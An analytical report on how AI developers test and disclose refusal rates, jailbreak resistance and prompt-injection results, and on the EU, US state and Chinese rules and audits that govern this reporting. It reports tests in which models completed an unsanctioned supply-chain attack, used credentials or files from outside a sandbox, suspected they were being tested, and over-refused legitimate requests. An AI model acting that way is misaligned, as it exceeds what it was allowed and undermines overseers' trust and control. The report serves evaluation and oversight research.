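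Reporting benchmarks selectively can mislead readers even when every benchmark is sound. If six equally safe developers were compared on 17 unrelated measures, and chance decided who led on each, every developer would have about a 95% chance of leading on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but a developer that picks its benchmarks after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. Developers lose most of this freedom if they name their benchmarks before testing and publish every result.

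### Why imperfect common benchmarks are still worth having

Some security experts doubt that benchmarks are useful for AI security. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) recommends a report that rejects the idea of securing an AI system by maximising a benchmark score. It argues that benchmarks don't work even for measuring capabilities, which are simpler than security. The report gives the example of software, where over 30 years engineers moved from attacking finished programs towards standards for how companies build them.

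This is a strong argument against treating a score as a certificate, but a less convincing one against having common tests, because without them companies would go back to describing their safeguards in their own terms. FAR.AI notes that companies usually compare a model with its predecessor, which shows progress but not whether the model is good. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. A process standard wouldn't provide one, since two companies can follow the same procedures and end up with safeguards of very different strength.

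FAR.AI's test has an imperfect judge and leaves out the most dangerous attacks, yet it revealed a difference that no company's own report would have shown. A customer choosing between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can read each developer's description of its safeguards, and can also see from the leaderboard that the same 1,500 attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks on one and none on the other. A common benchmark works best for finding large gaps like this and exposing failures that a developer could have prevented, but it is poor at ranking the leading models. NIST recommends looking at results for individual tasks as well as the total, because a good average can hide a task on which an attacker nearly always succeeds.

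## What AI developers' published reports disclose

A leaderboard covers only what its organisers chose to test, so customers also depend on what developers publish about their own models. As of December 2026, the newest models are only weeks old. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, and Google completed its Gemini 4 line the next day. Gray Swan's December tracker also includes xAI's Grok 4.7.

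These companies' documents report several figures that could be compared with the invented developer's 98% refusal rate, but the figures' names and definitions differ.

### OpenAI: safe completions and jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests of how the model handles harmful requests. For the main test, OpenAI collected difficult conversations from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The score is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. Refusals and safe partial answers both count as successes. OpenAI ran the test without the released model's surrounding filters to see how the model behaves on its own.

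In its report on the previous model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI called the main measure "not_unsafe" and applied it to the model's output. The definition in the new report also covers actions. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its reports, because its policies, graders and test sets change. Even the new report's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

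OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate how much stronger Astra is against other attacks. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would beat earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models' lower scores are therefore expected.

This effect can be large. If an old and a new model are equally strong, and each independently fails on a random 10% of 1,000 attacks, then keeping only the 100 attacks that beat the old model gives it a score of 0% and the new one about 90%. The 91.5% figure may have some of this bias if OpenAI chose the cyber attacks in the same way.

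OpenAI's multi-turn test is better evidence of a real improvement because its attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers and differ from the attackers OpenAI used in training. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI reports the success rate for a range of limits on the number of attempts, and Astra did better than earlier models.

OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%, which makes failures about 18 times rarer. But the rate is an average per query. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 19%.

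An outside test found an important weakness in Astra's behaviour as an agent that OpenAI's summary did not show. OpenAI's report says Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. UK AISI tested the models in simulated cyber security scenarios, and according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These results can both be right, because coding tasks rarely give a model reason to attack anyone. Completing an attack also takes skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model may have tried and failed. UK AISI ran its test without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

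In its report on the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI says it adjusted their refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such an adjustment can also increase over-refusal.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that compliance with the under-18 safety policy in difficult conversations rose from 77–80% to 91–94%. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports a slight rise in unnecessary refusals of legitimate requests. The results come from different tests, so they don't prove that stricter behaviour towards teenagers caused the extra refusals. A parent and a business customer could reasonably weigh the two results differently when judging whether the new version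 is better.

### Anthropic: one model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards in cyber security and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. A safety result for "the model" can therefore mean little to a Fable customer unless Anthropic states which safeguards were on.

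Fable's safeguards also make refusals harder to count. When they block a request, an older model responds instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 takes over for cyber security and Opus 5 for biology. The older model may refuse, answer safely or give harmful help. Counting every block as a refusal could overstate the refusal rate, so the judge has to read the response the user receives.

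Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% in cyber security and 40% in biology. TecAdmin describes these as blocks on legitimate requests, while Help Net Security reports the fall without that qualification. The difference matters because a fall in total blocks could mean that more harmful requests get through. For example, if the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 400 of them harmful, and the new ones blocked 450, those 450 could include all 400 harmful requests or none of them. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but confirming this would require separate results for harmful and legitimate requests.

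Anthropic has also changed which requests its models should refuse. In July 2026, it reported that Opus 5 permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks them in compiled programs, where attackers use them more often. It later made a similar change for Fable 5.1. After such a change, an answer that once counted as a failure counts as correct behaviour, and refusing the same request counts as over-refusal. Testers comparing models from before and after the change have to grade both under the same policy.

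Anthropic's full system cards report a harmless response rate for requests that break its rules. The rate was 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The share of answers that weren't harmless fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The test used single messages, so it doesn't cover long conversations, and the figure isn't comparable with the invented developer's 98%.

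Anthropic measured refusals of benign requests separately from responses to harmful ones, but it discusses the two together. Its summary of the Opus 5 results describes the harmless response rate as high and over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model. A month earlier, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

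Anthropic is clearer about sample size in its test of whether models escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. It put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Out of 1,800 scenarios, that is about 56 for Mythos 5.2 and 59 for Opus 5.5, so chance could easily explain the difference between them, but not the improvement on Mythos 5.1. The test doesn't measure how often the models refuse harmful requests from users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

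Help Net Security names three outside testers: UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. A stronger version is the cautious choice for testing dangerous abilities, but the results are a poor guide to the released model's refusals.

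### Google and xAI

Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October emphasised cyber defence. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) lists Google's scores as 88.2% for finding vulnerabilities, 54.8% for testing whether attackers could exploit them and 71.0% for repairing them. These skills are useful to defenders, but attackers can use them too, so Carbon's safeguards matter. The scores don't measure how often Carbon refuses an attacker's request. FORSMILE found no independent replication of them.

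Google at first gave Carbon only to selected cyber defenders, and according to FORSMILE the announcement didn't explain the restriction. Google also took part in voluntary testing by the US government before release.

xAI appears as SpaceXAI in some 2026 publications, including Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, which covers the release of Grok 4.5. The results for Grok from FAR.AI and Gray Swan are outside measurements. They help a customer judge the model, but they are no evidence of what xAI itself discloses.

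### The four developers side by side

In this table, "not stated" means that the developer's description of its tests omits the detail. "Not examined" means that the detail would appear in a document this comparison doesn't cover, so the developer may have disclosed it there. The comparison doesn't cover Google's model card for Gemini 4, xAI's documents or Anthropic's full system card for the 5.2 models.

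| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Google: Gemini 4 | xAI: Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Metric and definition** | Safe completion rate: share of cases in which the answer and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. Fixed jailbreaks: share of attacks refused | Blocks by Fable's safeguards. Earlier Claude reports: harmless response rate | Not examined | Not examined |
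| **Number of test items** | Not stated | More than 1,800 sandbox scenarios; refusal tests not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| **Attempts** | Range of budgets for multi-turn jailbreaks; not stated for fixed ones | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| **Judge** | Criteria for a safe answer, but not the judge's type or version | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| **Uncertainty** | 95% confidence intervals for fixed jailbreaks | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
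| **Over-refusal** | Chart of safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Earlier Claude reports: separate rate for benign requests | Not examined | Not examined |
| **Safeguards on or off** | Production filters off for the main safety test and jailbreaks; protections on for under-18 tests | Strict in Fable, looser in Mythos; setting for each test not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
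| **Outside testers** | Gray Swan, UK AISI | UK AISI, Frontier Design, METR | US government (Carbon) | Not examined |
| **Fixes retested** | Reruns of earlier jailbreaks, plus new automated attacks | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| **Tested and released model** | Released system adds filters that most refusal tests left out | METR tested an early version | Not examined | Not examined |

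The entries can't be used to rank the developers because they measure different things. OpenAI's 91.5% is a share of attacks, Anthropic's 55% is a change in the number of blocks, and Google's 88.2% is a score for finding software flaws.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Comparing developers' disclosures fairly requires using the same checklist for every report. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the STREAM checklist to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025.

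Three analysts judged whether each chemical or biological benchmark in a developer's report met each STREAM criterion fully, partly or not at all. Usually, two of them first assessed a report separately, then all three discussed the verdicts and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The companies' safety teams received the results and could object before publication.

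At least one developer partly or fully satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and eight of those fully. Any single test did much worse:

| Report | Best-documented test: criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. It compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but couldn't judge how worrying the scores were. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

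Small changes to a test's format also affected what its results showed. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when each question had one correct choice. The test's creators later used a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement that the easier format had not shown. They published their recommendation to use the harder format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

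No developer satisfied the other seven criteria. None printed an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning.

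Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, the standard they used to grade the companies' reports. STREAM came out after those reports, so the companies couldn't have aimed to meet it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that other people could reasonably reach different verdicts. Their results cover 2025 and exclude red teaming, so they can't show how well any developer documents refusals now.

OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra includes some of the details readers need to interpret refusal results, such as confidence intervals for fixed jailbreaks, a clear statement that production filters were off, and results for several limits on the number of attempts. It also has a dated change log. This doesn't show that biology reporting has improved as much. Discussing Mythos 5.2's biology results, thezvi still asks what higher score would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, a question similar to one that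 all three developers left open in 2025.

### Missing details across 5,816 models

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for missing information on a much larger scale. They built a tool that combines published scores with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and marks what is missing. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). Most of these results are unrelated to red teaming, but the gaps would cause the same problems in a red-team report.

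Of the records for 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Records of agent tests never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

Developers' own records contained the least detail. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic details, and the developers' records contained 0.0%.

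Descriptions of the benchmarks were also thin. They always included the score, but for half of the benchmarks they had 10.7% or less of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as what the test measures and its known limitations.

Readers can seldom check one source against another, because 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Among pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% had results that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. In a narrower set of 181 groups with results from different organisations, 94 (52%) had differences above the threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size. Safety benchmarks were less likely than most to have results from developers alone (0.8%, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks).

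A developer may have published a detail even where the field is empty, because Reuel and colleagues collected much of their data from leaderboards and evaluation software and may have missed details that appear only in a company's PDF. Some fields are also going out of date. TecAdmin notes that Anthropic tells programmers to leave out the temperature setting with Fable 5.2, whose default reasoning effort is "high". A tester who wants others to repeat a result on that model should report the effort level instead. Still, the large difference between developers and outside evaluators on the same pairs suggests that many developers publish a score without the settings behind it.

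### Why developers leave details out

Security is the most serious reason for withholding both sample questions about biological weapons and test methods. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers remove the most sensitive parts of a question, such as the name of the pathogen, and publish the rest, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. For test methods, Reed and colleagues recommend an attestation from an independent party, as STREAM does, which would also protect commercially valuable methods.

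Developers also worry about contamination. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one example carries much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark, and readers can still see what kind of question was used. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test addresses a related problem by taking half its prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data for Astra. OpenAI could disclose this without publishing any of the prompts.

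Some developers may avoid announcing in advance which results would change their minds because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this, but recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, which they could later revise with an explanation. This seems reasonable, particularly as OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally.

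A more ordinary problem is the pace of releases. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year, or about one a week. That schedule leaves safety teams little time to write, but many of the missing details take only minutes to add. Reed and colleagues point out that developers can copy the number of questions and the human scores from a benchmark's original paper. Developers must also have a record of the test settings, since they needed them to run the test.

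OpenAI saves some work by adding related models to an existing report, as it did with GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra report. It also corrects reports after publication. On 22 September it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days, so citations of such reports should include the date of the version used.

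## What laws and formal standards require

None of the laws and standards below requires a developer to publish a refusal rate, and only two documents, both Chinese, set a number for it. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to document their red teaming, but those records go to regulators. In California, New York and Illinois, large developers must publish reports about catastrophic risks, and these reports may include red-team results.

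A company can face fines for breaking a statute. A code of practice is voluntary, though following one may be the simplest way for a company to show that it obeys a statute. A technical standard comes from a standards body and binds nobody until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose reach or potential for harm could significantly affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks.

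The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places a model on the market by building it into its own product, so it can't avoid the duty by never selling the model separately. The invented developer would have to document its red teaming if its assistant ran on its own model and that model carried systemic risk. If it rented the model from another company, the duty would fall mainly on that company.

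For models with systemic risk, the technical documentation listed in Annex XI of the Act includes evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them and, where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming. The annex doesn't require the number of attempts per request, the judge's error rates or a log of findings, so two developers could both comply even if their files differed greatly in quality.

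National authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's body for general-purpose AI, can ask for this documentation. The EU AI Act requires them to keep it confidential, including any trade secrets in it. Businesses that build on the model receive separate documents under Annex XII but have no right to the Annex XI file. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists supplying the Annex XII documents among the provider's duties.

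Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. RT-007, the phishing answer in the invented developer's log, would not normally count as one, because it did not harm the tester who found it.

The Act sets no minimum refusal rate. A developer that carefully documents a 60% refusal rate has met its duty to document, but it may not have met its separate duty to reduce systemic risks.

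Nobody has finished a standard for red teaming, so the phrase "standardised protocols" is awkward for red teamers. If the EU adopts a harmonised standard (one that the Commission requests and recognises), regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the duties it covers. Until then, a company can follow an approved code of practice or show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

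Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the AI Office a model report on each model with systemic risk, covering its risks, its evaluations and the measures against misuse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the NAAIMES guidance on automated tests, points out that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

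- Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. The invented developer can't show this for its 98%, because it never compared its judge with human readers.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Four employees wrote the 500 requests in plain English, so this would be hard to show too.
- Reproducibility means that other people can repeat the test and get the same result. The developer does better here, because its annex gives the judge's version and instructions, although an outsider would still need the 498 unpublished requests.

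The Code therefore sets stricter requirements for the quality of evidence than the Act does, but neither sets a refusal rate. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

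### The American state laws

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. California has also passed two laws about the people who check AI companies.

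| Law | Applies from | What goes on record | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | In force | Safety framework; transparency report on each new frontier model | The public |
| **New York RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration details | The public and the state |
| **Illinois SB 315** | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | The public (audit report with redactions); the state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
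| **California SB 813** | Criteria due by January 2028 | Verification organisations' methods, governance and funding | A state agency and the Legislature |
| **California AB 1405** | January 2029 | Audit results, the evidence for them and their limitations | The audited company |

None of the five sets a minimum refusal rate. DLA Piper (2026) describes the first three as transparency and reporting laws that place few restrictions on how companies develop or release their models.

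Red-team results are most likely to appear in the transparency report. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, large developers in Illinois must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Red-team results are not a separate item, but they would belong in the report if the developer attacked its own safeguards as part of a risk assessment. RT-007 would probably be left out, because helping someone build a phishing website is harmful but not catastrophic.

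A developer can put the required information in its system card. SB 315 encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A summary could therefore report that the safeguards "performed well" without giving the number of attacks, and it is unclear how much more detail a regulator could demand.

Illinois differs most from California and New York in requiring audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the requirement applies to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. These developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. The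 auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for the safety framework, according to Wilson Sonsini.

Carahsoft, which supplies technology to American governments, says the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. It puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one.

A compliance audit may reveal little about a safety claim. Suppose the invented developer is large enough for the law to apply, and it promises in its framework to test refusals on 500 requests before every release. If it runs the test and records the result, it has kept its promise whether the assistant refuses 98% or 60% of the requests. The rate would matter to the auditor only if the framework also set a threshold, such as the 475 refusals in the developer's own report. Because the auditor checks the company against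 its own promises, a cautious company has a reason to promise very little. The law reduces that danger by requiring the framework to address certain subjects, including risk assessment, mitigations and outside evaluation (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Federal rules could eventually replace some state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how Illinois can designate federal requirements, including audit requirements, that are at least as strict as its own. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable.

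California's two newer laws, both from September 2026, don't mention red teaming or require any company to undergo an audit. AB 1405 regulates auditors, requiring them to register with the state before they sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit a system they helped design, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months.

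The auditor's report must give the scope and results, the documents that support the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and the limitations, including any important gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor had. If such an audit covered the 98% claim and the developer refused to hand over the ten other answers, the auditor would have to put that in the report. This rule is better than many voluntary ones, but its effect is limited because the report goes to the audited company and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a regulator or court could still ask for them long after the model has gone out of use.

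SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they must report every year on their methods and any changes to their governance or funding, but they don't have to report what they found about any particular model.

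A company may still want such an audit because one provision makes it evidence in lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The value of that evidence will depend on the standards that the state's working groups identify. Those groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

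### China's refusal thresholds

The Chinese documents are much more specific. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from China's cyber security standards committee, TC260, supports the Interim Measures of 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* identifies those measures as the regulation that directly governs these services. A company that files its service with the authorities should carry out the safety assessment and submit the report.

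The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, built on this document and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks a recommended standard. Both documents call for two banks of test questions and give the same figures:

| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the bank** | At least 500 | At least 500 |
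| **Coverage** | 17 risks, at least 20 questions on each | Subjects such as China's political system, history, culture, gender and health, at least 20 questions on each |
| **Random sample for the test** | At least 300 | At least 300 |
| **Refusal rate** | At least 95% | At most 5% |

The thresholds are requirements in TC260-003, but in GB/T 45654-2025 they appear in an appendix of assessment methods "for Reference". The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 only calls for providers to refuse obviously extreme questions and those that obviously solicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. An assessor who uses the appendix must still mark a model as non-compliant if it misses either threshold.

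The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 does set a threshold for another test, which requires at least 90% of the model's output to be free of 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and check the answers once by hand and once with tools such as keyword rules or classifiers. A safe partial answer can pass, so the pass rate is closer to OpenAI's safe completion rate than to a refusal rate. For medical, counselling and similar services, the risks include answers that can't help the user, so an unhelpful refusal might fail.

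Under TC260-003, the assessment report includes a verdict on every provision, with supporting material. If the company assesses itself, at least three responsible people sign, although one person may sign in two roles. A company that misses a threshold has to explain why, and either prove that other measures achieve the same effect or describe how it plans to comply. The report then concludes that the service only partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 contains no instruction to publish the report, so customers may never see the rates.

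### What a required refusal rate can secure

Setting both thresholds is better than setting one, because a program that declined every message would fail the second. If the invented assistant got the same results on Chinese question banks, its 98% refusal rate would pass, but its 15% over-refusal rate would be three times the limit, so the developer would have to fix a problem that its report doesn't measure.

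The thresholds also give a regulator grounds to reject a system that performs very badly, and they are easy to check. Meeting them is much weaker evidence that a system is safe.

Neither document defines "refusal" in its list of definitions. The hypothetical assistant would score 92% and fail if only outright refusals counted, but it would score 96% and pass if safe partial answers also counted.

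With only 300 questions, chance also affects the score. A model that refuses 285 of them scores exactly 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%. The model would have to refuse at least 293 for the whole interval to lie above the threshold.

A model can also pass while failing completely on one subject. Suppose a bank of 500 questions has 20 about promoting terrorism, and a model answers all 20 but refuses everything else. A random sample of 300 would include about 12 of those 20, so the model would refuse about 96% of the sample and pass.

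The required subjects also limit what the results show. Of the 17 risks, nine are kinds of discrimination and eight are kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography. One of those eight is a general category for other illegal content. A company could meet the minimums without asking any questions about phishing or nerve agents, even though TC260-003 has a separate instruction for providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons.

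The rules also treat some refusals differently for specialised models. For example, a company whose model has nothing to do with history can leave history out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but it then has to include history in the bank of questions the model should refuse. Refusing a history question could therefore count as over-refusal for a general chatbot and as correct behaviour for a medical one. This is sensible for each product, but it means their refusal rates aren't comparable.

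The company can write the test questions itself and, under TC260-003, also carry out the assessment. The refusal tests don't require jailbreaks or repeated attempts. GB/T 45654-2025 also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it. Reusing those questions in the refusal test would contaminate it. Monthly updates to the question banks would help, but TC260-003 only recommends them, and not following a recommendation doesn't affect the overall verdict.

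GB/T 45654-2025 improves on its predecessor, TC260-003, in one respect. Its question banks must cover every language and type of output that the service supports, whereas TC260-003 could let a company test only in Chinese. According to an introductory note to the English translation, it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China.

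### Standards for red teaming

An international standard, once finished, could help specify what Article 55 means by "standardised protocols". The closest candidate is ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a technical specification on red teaming for all types of AI system. Its planned scope includes definitions, the choice of attacks, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and Serbia's standards institute still listed it at that early stage in March 2026.

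EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems and covers threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection. The requirements help protect a system from attackers, but they don't define how to calculate a refusal rate. Meeting a European standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission has recognised that standard as a harmonised standard under the Act.

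Red teamers might also turn to NIST's AI 800-2, a voluntary draft on the related subject of automated benchmarks. Its comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The centre that wrote it expects to issue voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its best-practice document in July 2026. The document does not cover red teaming, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network may cover these subjects later.

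A proposed part 8 of the same ISO/IEC series would cover safety and quality tests of systems that take text and produce text. The proposal includes red teaming with prompts but excludes other attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data. ISO/IEC plan to describe what a good assessment must achieve without setting quantities such as a minimum number of prompts.

This is the opposite of the Chinese approach, which sets a minimum of 500 questions. That minimum is easy to check, but a company can reach it with near-copies of a few questions. A standard without numbers is harder to meet by padding the test set, but assessors may disagree about whether 100 prompts are enough. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers choose the number and require them to report and justify it.

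## What independent auditors need to check

If a standard doesn't set the number of test requests, an outsider has to judge whether the developer chose a sensible number and reported the result fairly. State laws will soon require some developers to hire auditors, but they don't explain how to check a claim such as "98% refusal". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says one purpose of outside assessments is to confirm developers' claims. Suppose the hypothetical developer hires an auditor to do this.

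### Fixing the claim and finding every run

The auditor first agrees with the developer on the exact wording of the claim, because the wording determines what the auditor has to check. If the claim is that an automated judge marked 490 of 500 answers as refusals, the auditor only has to count. A broader claim, that the assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests like those tested, also requires checking the judge, the requests and the assistant.

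Before looking at the data, the auditor writes down what counts as a refusal, how many answers to read and which result would contradict the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends registering such choices in advance so that early findings can't influence the criteria.

The auditor then compares the tested system with the one that customers use. The released assistant can search the web, which the tested build of 3 March could not. The developer has also added a filter rule and retrained the model since then, so the 98% may not apply to the assistant customers now have. Release records show the version, system prompt and filter settings. The auditor also sends the same requests to both systems and checks whether the results differ more than two runs of one build would. If the systems differ, the developer can either repeat the test on the current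 assistant or add the build and date to its claim.

The auditor also needs a list of every test run, including those the developer stopped, discarded or repeated. Suppose the assistant really refuses 97% of such requests, and its failures are independent. One run of 500 requests has about an 11% chance of producing at least 490 refusals (98%), but ten runs have about a 70% chance of doing so at least once. A developer that reported only the best of ten runs could therefore report a 98% refusal rate without falsifying any data.

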